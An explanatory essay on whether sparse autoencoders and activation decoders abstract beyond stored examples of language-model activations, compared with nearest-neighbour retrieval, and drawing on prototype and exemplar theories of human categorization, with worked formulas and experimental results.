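# Do Learned Feature Dictionaries Abstract Beyond Stored Examples of Model Activations?

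## Activations, stores and learned dictionaries

Large language models compute with lists of numbers that people cannot interpret by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers encode. Since about 2023, much of this work has relied on training a second system on millions or billions of lists collected from a model. The trained system splits a new list into labelled parts or describes it in words. A simpler method is to store the collected lists, each with the text that produced it, and explain a new list by looking up the most similar stored ones. Researchers disagree about whether training recovers anything that the lookup misses.

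Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compared three methods on a guessing task. They used twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each fine-tuned by other researchers to hint at one secret word, such as "moon" or "salt", without stating it. They gave each version a prompt such as "Hint me" and saved a list of numbers from inside the model, at the marker that opens its turn. Each method then had to guess the word without seeing the model's reply. A retrieval agent named HARP fetched the ten most similar lists from a database of 26 million and guessed a word from the theme of the texts attached to them. A sparse autoencoder rewrote the list as a weighted sum of a few learned parts, and a small language model guessed from the labels of the top twenty parts. An activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to take such lists as input, was asked "What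 is the secret word?" and answered in English.

HARP's guess came from stored examples. The other two came from systems that kept no examples, only what training had produced from them. The question is whether what these systems kept is more than a compressed copy of the examples.

### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and revises that list layer by layer. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the list at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the list, so the list after any layer is the token's starting list plus everything the modules have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from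 the Inside*). An activation is this list at one layer and one token position. It can hold far more than the identity of its token. For example, the marker in the guessing task is only a piece of formatting, but the activation there carries evidence of a secret word.

The individual numbers in an activation are poor units of explanation because one number often rises for several unrelated concepts, and no operation on the running total favours one coordinate axis over another. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept has a direction f of length 1. The inner product of f with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of f to the activation pushes the model's output towards the concept.

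*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces the early evidence to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Later evidence comes from intervention. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position* that Anthropic manipulated one direction in a chatbot, which then always worked the Golden Gate Bridge into its responses. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, accepting it for some concepts and listing counterexamples for others, including concepts that models spread over several interacting subspaces.

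### Superposition

A model seems to represent millions of concepts but has only thousands of dimensions per layer, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than an activation has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five concept directions spaced 72° apart in a plane. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is f₁ + f₂, and projecting it onto f₁ gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from concept 2, which a reader of the activation can tolerate.

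The same pentagon can also produce a worse mixture. Directions 1 and 3 are 144° apart with direction 2 midway between them, so f₁ + f₃ points exactly along f₂, with about 0.62 times its length. An activation that holds concepts 1 and 3 is therefore the same list of numbers as one that holds concept 2 alone at lower strength, and no tool could tell the two apart from the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the general point that an activation can be a weighted sum of concept vectors even if a linear probe can't read each weight back.

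The trouble is milder in a real model because only a few concepts are active on any one token, and because spaces of thousands of dimensions have far more room than a plane. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that single numbers can respond to several concepts even when there are enough numbers for each concept to have its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where no superposition exists.

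### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a great many, one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. A dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate activations, and each direction in it is an atom. (Many papers call atoms "features" or "latents".) A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns such a dictionary by rebuilding each activation from a few atoms. In a slightly simplified notation, the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline is:

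z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation and b is a learned offset that the network subtracts before encoding and restores afterwards. The encoder matrix E has one row per atom. It turns the activation into a list z of coefficients, which is usually much longer than x, and ReLU replaces every negative coefficient with zero. The vector c shifts the point at which each atom becomes active. The decoder is linear: the columns of D are the atoms, and the reconstruction x̂ is their sum, weighted by z. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the loss

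L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over the sample. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and the constant λ sets how much they count. Without the second term, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, observe, the network could reconstruct its input well and disentangle nothing. Implementers usually also fix the length of the atoms or include it in the penalty, since otherwise training could shrink the coefficients, lengthen the atoms to match, and lower the loss with no gain in sparsity.

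The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of atoms that clearly belong in the sum. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and leaves only the reconstruction term in the loss. Values of k between 32 and 150 are common. In both versions, the encoder is a fixed function that chooses the atoms in one pass. Older dictionary methods use sparse coding, which solves a new optimization problem for each activation and is too slow to run over the activations of a large language model.

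These dictionaries can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million atoms, roughly 65% of which never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 atoms were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

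A dictionary can reach a low loss without finding structure. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that, in the extreme case of k = 1 and unlimited atoms, an autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering atoms densely through the space, and a researcher would learn nothing from it. Such a dictionary would in effect be a collection of examples. Their actual dictionary had 2,500 training tokens for every atom, so it could not have stored each activation separately, but this ratio does not show how much its atoms generalize.

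### Labels

Training produces atoms without labels. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the loss depends only on reconstruction and sparsity, and would be just as low if no person could interpret any of the atoms. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, a researcher labels an atom after training by giving a language model some texts on which the atom's coefficient is high and some on which it is low, and asking what the high ones share. One atom in their table has the label "Byzantine Empire", and the texts that activate it include English, French and Spanish phrases about Byzantium. To grade a label, the researcher has a language model mark whether the concept is present in new texts, then measures how well the marks agree with the coefficients.

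The grading detects wrong labels more reliably than overly broad ones. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader explanation "stop" still scored high. A label can also describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the atom responds to, and Šekrst and Geld warn that such a label may fail when the texts change.

### Activation stores and nearest-neighbour retrieval

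An activation store is a database of saved activations, each kept with the text that produced it. Balasubramanian and Feizi built theirs from about 3,900 documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. They ran the documents through each model and saved one layer's activation at every token, along with a window of surrounding text with the token marked. This gave 26 million entries for each model and layer.

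Nearest-neighbour retrieval returns the stored activations most similar to a given one. The usual measures of similarity are the inner product and the cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. When all the vectors have about the same length, the two measures give nearly the same ranking.

Before any search, Balasubramanian and Feizi subtract the average activation of the corpus from every vector. The algebra shows why. Call the average m, and write the query as m + q and a stored activation as m + v. Their inner product is

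(m + q)·(m + v) = m·m + m·q + m·v + q·v

For a given query, the terms m·m and m·q are the same for every stored activation, so only m·v and q·v determine the ranking. The term q·v measures the similarity the researcher wants, but m·v doesn't depend on the query, so when m is long, the same stored activations rank highly every time. In practice, these are generic neighbours unrelated to the content. Subtracting m leaves only q·v. The offset b in the SAE can serve a similar purpose. Balasubramanian and Feizi also remove from each query the ten directions along which the stored activations vary most, and they can exclude matches on punctuation and words like "the". A working store therefore relies on a few summary statistics as well as its examples.

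Dictionaries also rely on stored examples. To label an atom, someone has to search an activation store for the texts on which the atom's coefficient is highest. In a plain ReLU autoencoder, this search ranks saved activations by their inner product with the atom's row of E. HARP starts its search from the activation that needs explaining, whereas labelling starts from a direction that training produced. The value of the training therefore depends on whether searching from its directions finds anything that searching from the activations themselves, or from simple averages of them, would miss.

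### Activation decoders

An activation decoder is a language model trained to describe an activation or answer questions about it. The oracle in the guessing task answers questions. The natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) write a free-form description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from it.

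### What the training has to justify

Training a dictionary takes a lot of storage and computation. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, report that large training runs require storing several terabytes of activations. Producing the activations takes longer than learning from them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that on Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, running the text through the model takes about 25 times as long as the autoencoder's training passes.

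Building a store requires those runs too, so the comparison depends on how many activations each method needs. Balasubramanian and Feizi count about a billion for the public Gemma autoencoders and 26 million for their own method. Koriagin and colleagues found that the gap can be smaller, because an autoencoder can train on the same activations repeatedly. At their largest training budget, a dictionary of about 16,000 atoms came close to its best reconstruction with 20 to 40 million distinct activations, which is about the size of the HARP store. A dictionary of about 128,000 atoms needed 160 to 320 million. Dictionaries also have to be trained and labelled, but HARP uses more compute per question because a language model has to run the searches and read the results. Retrieval takes less work to set up, but a researcher with enough activations to explain might still prefer to build a dictionary.

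Training cannot make up for missing data either. If a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, a sample of U activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens has about a 7% chance of being missing from a store of 26 million activations. This figure is approximate because nearby tokens in real text are related. Koriagin and colleagues use the formula to explain why repeated passes over a sample cannot teach an autoencoder a concept that the sample lacks.

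The main justification for training a dictionary is therefore that training finds structure that merely searching the data would not. Training is supposed to produce an abstraction, meaning a representation that keeps what instances share, or the parts they are made of, and that works without the instances. Balasubramanian and Feizi doubt that current methods achieve this. They suggest viewing an SAE or an activation oracle as a "lossy database", and they hold that retrieval with some simple linear algebra recovers most of what the trained tools do. Defenders of dictionaries reply that atoms are reusable parts, and Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are valuable for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for decoders because free text can express what a weighted sum of fixed atoms cannot. A more modest possibility is that summaries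 do help, but that averages and differences of averages, which need no training, are good enough. Psychologists have a similar long-running dispute about human categories, between prototype theorists, who think that people form summaries, and exemplar theorists, who think that people compare new cases with remembered ones.

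## Prototype and exemplar models of categories

Both theories grew out of doubts about an older view, on which a category such as "bird" is defined by features that every member has and that together suffice for membership. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked 400 students to list the attributes of items from six everyday categories, such as furniture and fruit, with twenty items in each. In four categories, only one attribute held for all twenty items, and in the other two, none did. "You eat it" was true of every fruit, but also of many other things. Most of the shared attributes belonged to only some members of a category.

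Rosch and Mervis then gave each attribute one point for every item in the category that had it, and scored each item by adding up the points for its attributes. Items with high scores tended to be those that other people had rated as good examples of the category. A chair, for instance, is a better example of furniture than a telephone.

### Prototypes

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch called the prototype of a natural category a "convenient grammatical fiction" and warned against concluding that people carry an ideal chair or bird in their heads. People agree on which members of a category are better examples, and any theory of categories has to fit those judgments, but the judgments don't show what people store. Rosch pointed out that someone could arrive at them by counting attributes, or by storing a set of exemplars and matching new cases to it.

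Other psychologists did propose a stored summary. Posner and Keele taught people to sort distorted versions of prototype patterns without showing them the prototypes. In their 1968 abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, they report that people then classified a category's prototype more easily than other new patterns from the same category. They concluded that people abstract information about the prototype from stored instances. They could not tell whether this happens during learning or only when people first see the prototype, and the second possibility is close to an exemplar theory.

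Stephen Reed turned the idea into a model that predicts particular choices. Reed and Friedman (1973) state in *Perceptual vs conceptual categorization* that people create an internal pattern for the central tendency of each category and assign a new item to the category whose pattern is closest. One of their categories was a suburb with five residents, each described by age, income, number of children and years of education after high school. The average resident is 39, earns $10,000 a year, and has 4.2 children and two years of further education. No resident fits that description. Smith and Medin (1981) call this a summary representation, a single description of a class that replaces separate descriptions of its members.

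### Exemplars

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify entirely from stored exemplars. A new item acts as a cue that retrieves similar exemplars, along with the category each belongs to. Medin and Schaffer allowed that people know things about whole categories, but claimed that this knowledge does not affect classification independently of the exemplars. Each exemplar is a record of one instance rather than a summary of several, though the record may be incomplete. For example, a learner who suspects that colour decides the category may store very little about shape.

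Medin and Schaffer's context model also has an unusual rule for similarity, which multiplies values across dimensions. Each dimension on which two items differ gets a value between 0 and 1, lower for bigger differences, and the product of these values is the overall similarity. Medin and Schaffer illustrate the rule with a mannequin, which resembles a human in many ways but is not alive. That one difference has a value near zero, which brings the whole product near zero. If people added up the resemblances instead, they would judge the mannequin to be fairly human.

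Under this rule, a close match and a distant one together count for more than two moderate matches. If every mismatch multiplies the similarity by s, two exemplars that each differ from the new item on two dimensions contribute a total of 2s². One exemplar that differs on a single dimension and another that differs on three contribute s + s³, which is larger by s(1 − s)², although the average number of mismatches is two in both cases. Prototype models of Reed's kind add up the evidence from each dimension separately, so they do not produce this effect.

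Medin and Schaffer give an example with four two-valued dimensions, such as colour, form, size and position, coded as 0 or 1. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. Taking the most common value on each dimension gives the prototypes 1111 for A and 0000 for B. A new item, 0101, differs from each prototype on two dimensions, so a prototype model with equal weights gives both categories the same probability. But the new item differs from 0001, a member of A, on only one dimension, and from every member of B on two. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by s = 0.3, the item's similarities to the members of A add up to 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 = 0.417, and those to the members of B add up to 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. A's share of the total is 0.61, which is the context model's predicted probability that a person will answer "A".

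### The formulas

In 1986, Robert Nosofsky extended this model to dimensions with any number of values. As *The generalized context model* (2012) summarizes it, people represent a category by storing individual exemplars and classify objects by their similarity to them. The items are points in a space. The distance between items x and y is

d(x, y) = (Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^r)^(1/r)

where i runs over the dimensions. With r = 1 the distance is the sum of the weighted differences, and with r = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. Similarity falls off exponentially:

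s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

An exemplar model then adds up the new item's similarities to all the stored members of a category, while a prototype model takes its similarity to the category's average, m:

exemplar: S_A(x) = Σ s(x, a), over all members a of A

prototype: S_A(x) = s(x, m_A)

The choice rule is the same for both:

P(A | x) = S_A(x) / (S_A(x) + S_B(x))

When r = 1, the exponential of the sum becomes a product of exponentials, one for each dimension, which is Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule.

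The attention weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. Raising one makes items that differ on that dimension less similar and leaves less weight for the rest. Reed and Friedman calculated the weights that would best separate their two suburbs and got 0.46 for age, 0.24 each for income and number of children, and 0.06 for education. The sensitivity c (unrelated to the vector c in the autoencoder's equations) controls how quickly similarity drops with distance. In experiments, researchers usually estimate the weights and sensitivity from people's answers.

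A one-dimensional example shows how much the two models can differ. Category A has members at 1, 2 and 9 on a line, and category B has members at 5, 6 and 7. The test item is at 8.5, and c = 1.

In the exemplar model, the distances to the members of A are 7.5, 6.5 and 0.5, which give similarities of about 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.6065, a total of 0.609. Almost all of that total comes from the member at 9. The distances to the members of B are 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which give similarities of about 0.030, 0.082 and 0.223, a total of 0.335. The probability of A is 0.609 / (0.609 + 0.335), or about 0.64.

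For the prototype model, the category averages are 4 and 6. The test item is 4.5 away from the first and 2.5 away from the second, so the similarities are 0.011 and 0.082, and the probability of A is about 0.12. The two models disagree here because A's members form two separate groups, and A's average lies in the gap between them.

The size of the disagreement depends on c:

| Sensitivity c | P(A), exemplar model | P(A), prototype model |
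|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | less than 0.001 |

When c is small, exp(−cd) is close to 1 − cd, so the exemplar model's answer effectively depends only on the average distance to each category's members. Reed and Friedman tested this average-distance rule as a separate model. The exemplar model's answers are then often close to those of a prototype model, although it has not stored an average. When c is large, the nearest exemplar determines the answer almost entirely. Nosofsky and Johansen later used changes in sensitivity and attention to explain, with exemplars alone, many results that other psychologists had credited to prototypes or rules.

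Later versions of the model raise each S to a power γ before comparing them, because people often choose the likelier category more consistently than the plain choice rule predicts. With γ = 2, the exemplar model's 0.64 becomes 0.77. In a prototype model with one average per category, γ is redundant because squaring exp(−cd) is the same as doubling c.

### Categories as probability distributions

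Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, in *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995), connected these models to density estimation, a standard problem in statistics. Suppose each category's members are drawn from a probability distribution whose density is high where members are common. Someone who knew the densities, and how common each category is, could make the fewest possible errors by always picking the more probable category for each item. A learner has to estimate the densities from examples.

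On this reading, a prototype model is a parametric estimate. It assumes that the density has a certain shape, such as a single symmetrical peak, and uses the examples only to locate the peak. An exemplar model is a kernel estimate, which puts a small peak on every example and adds them up. On a line, for a category with n members, the estimate is

f_A(x) = (c / 2n) Σ exp(−c|x − a|)

where the factor in front makes the total area 1. The sum is the S_A(x) of the exemplar model, so S_A(x) equals n · f_A(x) multiplied by 2/c. The choice rule has 2/c in every term, and it cancels. What remains is the probability that x belongs to A, provided that the estimated densities are right and that each category is as common in the world as among the examples. Here c controls the width of the peaks.

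Parametric estimates need few examples because they have few parameters, but they stay wrong if the assumed shape is wrong. A million more examples near 1, 2 and 9 would only give a more precise average, which would still describe none of them. A kernel estimate can approach a density of almost any shape as examples accumulate and the peaks narrow, but the number of examples it needs rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so even 26 million examples would be far too few if activations filled the space evenly. Retrieval can work only to the extent that activations are concentrated in a much smaller part of the space.

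### Models in between

Statisticians can also take an intermediate approach and describe a density with a few peaks. Rosseel (1996), in *Connectionist Models of Categorization*, built a model of categorization from such a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. A mixture with one peak per category is a kind of prototype model, and it becomes an exemplar model when it has one narrow peak per example. Davis (2013) describes exemplar models as storing a set of points, prototype models as storing a summary statistic, and cluster models as storing a set of statistics.

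SUSTAIN, which Love, Medin and Gureckis published in 2004, builds its clusters as it learns, starting with one at the first item. When a new item arrives, the model predicts its category from the most similar cluster. The cluster moves a little towards the item if the prediction is right; otherwise the item starts a new cluster. Suppose the items on the line arrive in the order 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 9. Item 1 starts a cluster for A, and item 2 joins it. Item 5 is nearest to that cluster but belongs to B, so it starts a second one, which 6 and 7 join. Item 9 is nearest to the B cluster but belongs to A, so it starts a third. The model now represents the regular items of each category with one cluster and the exception with its own. This result depends on the order of the items. If 9 had come straight after 1, it would have joined the A cluster, the only one that existed.

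The earlier formulas also apply to these three groups. Category A has an average at 1.5, counted twice because it covers two members, and a single exemplar at 9. Category B has an average at 6, counted three times. The probability of A for the item at 8.5 is then about 0.71, higher than the exemplar model's 0.64, because averaging B's members removes the one at 7, B's closest match to the test item. A partial summary can therefore give an answer outside the range between the pure prototype and pure exemplar models.

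Vanpaemel and Storms's varying abstraction model (2008) lets researchers estimate the degree of abstraction in people's categories. The model divides each category's members into groups in every possible way, replaces each group with its average, and applies Nosofsky's similarity and choice rules to the averages. Researchers then see which division best predicts people's answers. Putting all the members in one group gives the prototype model, and leaving each in its own group gives the exemplar model. In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms applied the varying abstraction model to thirty data sets that earlier researchers had used mainly to compare the prototype and exemplar models. Each data set had five items in one category and four in the other. Five items can be grouped in 52 ways and four in 15, so there are 780 possible representations,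 including those two models.

With so many candidate models, their starting probabilities matter. If all 780 start out equally likely, the prototype and exemplar models together get about a quarter of one per cent of the probability. Lee and Vanpaemel (2007) instead used hierarchical Bayesian methods to set the starting probabilities from existing theory. *Categorization as nonparametric Bayesian density estimation* (2008) takes another Bayesian approach and lets the number of clusters grow with the data, so it can model learners who begin with something like a prototype and come to rely on exemplars.

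A model can also adjust how much it generalizes without storing any averages. *Abstraction and Generalization* compared four intermediate models with prototype and exemplar models on six sets of categories, three artificial and three natural. The varying abstraction model and a plain exemplar model with adaptable sensitivity both did well across categories of different structure. Good generalization alone therefore does not show that a system has formed a summary.

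### Summaries and parts

Some of these terms carry over to activations directly. The average of a cluster of activations is a prototype. So is the average over all tokens that concern some topic. With ordinary straight-line distance and equal weights, an activation x is nearer to the average m_A than to m_B exactly when

(m_A − m_B) · x > (‖m_A‖² − ‖m_B‖²) / 2

The left side is the inner product of the activation with the difference between the two averages. A researcher who uses that difference as a concept direction with this threshold is applying a prototype model.

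Nearest-neighbour retrieval is an exemplar model that counts only the closest matches. Reed and Friedman tested such a rule with the one, three or five nearest patterns, and HARP uses ten activations. HARP also removes the ten most variable directions from its query, which in effect gives them an attention weight of zero. One large difference is that the exemplars in the psychological models come with category labels, whereas HARP's come with texts whose common theme a language model has to work out. HARP may therefore form an abstraction from the retrieved examples, but only when a question is asked. Posner and Keele could not rule out that people do the same.

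An SAE atom stands for a part of an item, so it is neither a prototype nor an exemplar, which both stand for whole items. Prototype and exemplar models measure how close a new item is to those wholes, whereas the same atom can contribute to activations that are otherwise far apart. The attributes in Rosch and Mervis's lists are parts in this sense. For example, "has legs" is true of chairs and horses, but it is not a typical chair, a typical horse, or an average of the two.

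A summary usually mixes several parts. Suppose that "Byzantium" and "French" have directions f₁ and f₂, and that each is either present at strength 1 or absent. If half of a researcher's texts about Byzantium are in French, the average of the texts' activations contains f₁ + 0.5 f₂, plus whatever else the texts share. If the researcher subtracts the average activation of texts on other subjects, half of them also in French, f₂ cancels and something close to f₁ remains. If the comparison texts are all in English, 0.5 f₂ stays in the result. A difference of averages can isolate a part without any training, but the researcher has to know which concept to look for and choose suitable comparison texts.

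Parts are useful because they can be combined. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, and a system that stored a prototype for every pair would need 4,950 prototypes and examples of each pair. A system that had learned the parts could represent a pair that was not among its examples. But an autoencoder's equation does not guarantee that its atoms are used this way. If only one atom can be active at a time, the dictionary sorts activations into clusters, and each atom works much like a prototype or, in Gao and colleagues' extreme case of unlimited atoms, like an exemplar. Even in an ordinary dictionary, if an atom is only ever active alongside the same few others, each is a separate part in the equation, but the group works as a single prototype.

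## Experiments built to separate prototypes from exemplars

Almost any model of categorization will put a prototype in the right category. Stephen Reed made this point in the early 1970s, and Medin and Schaffer concluded from it that experimenters must choose categories and test items carefully to tell the models apart. Early experiments did not do this, so both prototype and exemplar theorists could claim the results as support.

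### Dot patterns

Posner and Keele arranged nine dots to make each prototype, then distorted it by moving the dots at random. People classified prototypes they had never seen more easily than other new patterns. Medin and Schaffer add that, in this and similar experiments, people classify prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on.

In 1970 Posner and Keele added a delay of several days between learning and test. People got worse at classifying the patterns they had studied, but their accuracy on the prototype fell much less. This looks like evidence for two kinds of memory, a lasting summary and a set of instances that fade.

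In Medin and Schaffer's own first experiment, scores fell more over a week for trained cards than for new ones. Their 32 participants judged cards on a scale from 1 (confidently wrong) to 6 (confidently right), on which 3.5 is guessing. The average fell from 5.3 to 4.4 for trained cards and from 3.9 to 3.8 for new cards. New cards had little room to fall, but the difference remained among new cards that people had classified clearly above chance. People kept 64% of their advantage over guessing on those cards and 41% on the trained ones. Medin and Schaffer nevertheless argued that exemplars alone could produce both findings, because a prototype resembles many stored instances, while classifying an old item depends mostly on its own record.

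### The 5-4 design

To get a clearer test, Medin and Schaffer set closeness to the prototype against closeness to other members. Psychologists call the result the 5-4 design, after the number of training items in each category:

A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111

B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The digits stand for values on four dimensions, such as colour, form, size and number. The most common values give the prototypes 1111 and 0000. (B's members divide evenly on the second dimension, which researchers count as 0.)

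The important comparison is between 1110 and 1010. Item 1110 matches A's prototype on every dimension that 1010 does, and also on the second, so no choice of attention weights can make a prototype model favour 1010. But 1010 is one mismatch away from two other members of A and no members of B, whereas 1110 is one mismatch away from one other member of A and two members of B.

If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, item 1110 has a total similarity of 1.32 to the members of A and 0.41 to those of B, so the exemplar model assigns it to A with probability 0.76. For 1010, the totals are 1.42 and 0.13, and the probability is 0.92. Comparing the items with the two prototypes instead gives probabilities of 0.96 for 1110 and 0.50 for 1010. The table below includes three new items that, like 1010, are two mismatches from each prototype. Its last column gives the share of "A" answers in Medin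 and Schaffer's second experiment, which used geometric figures.

| Item | In training? | Exemplar model | Prototype model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | yes | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 1010 | yes | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1001 | no | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0101 | no | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0011 | no | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The exemplar model's predictions are close to the observed shares, even though the calculation uses a single similarity value. But each share comes from only 32 answers, and the difference between people's ratings of 1110 and 1010 at test was not statistically significant. The stronger evidence came from errors during training, where people averaged 4.9 on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010, a significant difference.

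A third experiment replaced the figures with schematic faces, and only 14 of the 32 participants mastered the categories. Those 14 again made reliably more errors on the face coded 1110 than on the comparison face, and all of them were slower to classify it in a later speeded phase. At test, though, participants called both faces A 97% of the time.

Medin and Schaffer also fitted two models to all the items, the context model and a general additive model that sums the evidence from each dimension. In the second experiment, the context model's predicted order of difficulty correlated at 0.99 with the order of people's learning errors, against 0.81 for the additive model. For answers at test, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.79 respectively, which hardly distinguishes the two models.

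### The advantage of old items

Over the next two decades, the 5-4 design became the main experimental support for exemplar theory. In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda reanalysed thirty data sets from eight articles that used the design. They pointed out that the categories are hard to learn, poorly structured and small enough to memorize, so the design may encourage people to store exemplars. They also found that the predicted advantage of 1010 over 1110 did not hold across the data sets as a whole.

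Their most important objection concerns the old-item advantage: people classify training items better than new items that are equally close to the prototype. In the table, people called the training item 1010 an A 88% of the time, but averaged only 57% on the three equally typical new items. An exemplar model predicts this kind of gap because a training item is perfectly similar to its own stored record. Without that record, the model's prediction for 1010 would drop from 0.92 to 0.76. A plain prototype model stores no individual items, so it must treat equally typical items the same whether or not they appeared in training.

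Smith and Minda concluded that exemplar models fitted the thirty data sets better only because they reproduced the old-item advantage. Other models fitted equally well once Smith and Minda gave them a way to favour training items. For example, a learner might rely on a prototype but also memorize the labels of nine cards, which would help only with those cards. On this account, the old-item advantage shows that people remember instances, which few prototype theorists denied, but does not show that people generalize from them.

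Nosofsky (2000) replied in *Exemplar representation without generalization*, objecting that many of the thirty data sets came from experiments that could not distinguish the models. Some had changed the training so much that people were no longer learning the 5-4 categories. He also found it implausible that a stored exemplar would help with an exact match but not with anything slightly different.

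Vanpaemel and colleagues then fitted all 780 versions of their varying abstraction model, including the pure prototype and exemplar models, to the same thirty data sets. Twenty-five models came first on at least one data set. The prototype model never came first and the exemplar model did so only twice, but the exemplar model had the best average rank. On nine data sets that they considered fair examples of the design, the exemplar model's average rank was about 6 out of 780, and the prototype model's was about 400.

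The order reversed when people had to answer under a deadline, with the prototype model averaging a rank of 13 and the exemplar model 138. People under time pressure may fall back on something coarser than the full set of exemplars, although there were only three such data sets. None of the 780 models included a separate memory that helped only with exact matches, so the analysis does not answer Smith and Minda's main objection.

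### Straight boundaries and the course of learning

Another way to test a prototype theory is to teach people categories that it says they cannot learn. A model that adds up weighted evidence from each dimension, as Reed's prototype model does, separates two categories by a straight boundary. So does a concept direction with a threshold. In Medin and Schaffer's first experiment, the categories had no such boundary:

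A: 1111, 1010, 0101

B: 0000, 1011, 0100

No weighted sum of the four dimensions can put 1010 and 0101, which belong to A, above a threshold and 1011 and 0100, which belong to B, below it. Each pair adds up to 1111, dimension by dimension, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same combined score.

Of the 32 participants, 27 learned the categories anyway. They then classified new cards that formed mirror-image pairs, such as 0111 and 1000. They called 0111 an A more readily than they called 1000 a B, and the other two pairs showed the same advantage for A. An additive model predicts no difference within a pair. The context model predicts the advantage, since 0111 is close to two members of A and none of B, while 1000 is close to one member of each category. The difference appeared even when the training cards were lying in front of the participants.

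A prototype theorist could reply that these are not proper categories, and that people had to memorize the awkward members. In response, Medin and Schaffer made their later categories separable by a straight boundary, but said nobody had shown that natural categories are. Prototype theory implies that people find separable categories easier to learn. Medin and Schwanenflugel tested this in 1981, and the results did not favour prototype theory.

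In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) suspected that psychologists were reaching these conclusions by looking only at the end of training. They had students sort six-letter nonsense words that were variations on prototypes such as "gafuzi" and "wysero". Each category had seven words, and the categories were easier to tell apart than those in the 5-4 design. Some students learned categories with a straight boundary. Others learned categories that each contained one word that looked more like the other category's prototype. Smith and Minda fitted both models separately to each student's answers in every block of 56 trials. They measured misfit by summing the squared differences between the predicted and observed proportions for the fourteen words.

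During the first 168 trials, the prototype model fitted better than the exemplar model, with an average misfit of 0.46 against 0.54 for the separable categories and 0.49 against 0.54 for the others. These gaps are small, so Smith and Minda simulated 500 students who used only prototypes and found a gap of about the same size (0.49 against 0.56). Simple rules based on one or two letters fitted the real students far worse than either model.

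In a second experiment, with 560 trials instead of 392, the exemplar model overtook the prototype model. Over the last 168 trials, the exemplar model's misfit was 0.20 against the prototype model's 0.43 for the separable categories, and 0.30 against 0.65 for the others. The prototype model's early lead reappeared only in the categories with exceptions. Smith and Minda proposed that people begin with something like a prototype and come to rely on individual words as they see the same ones repeatedly. But when the categories were small and poorly separated, the exemplar model did better from the start, which agrees with Vanpaemel and colleagues' results for early learning of the 5-4 categories.

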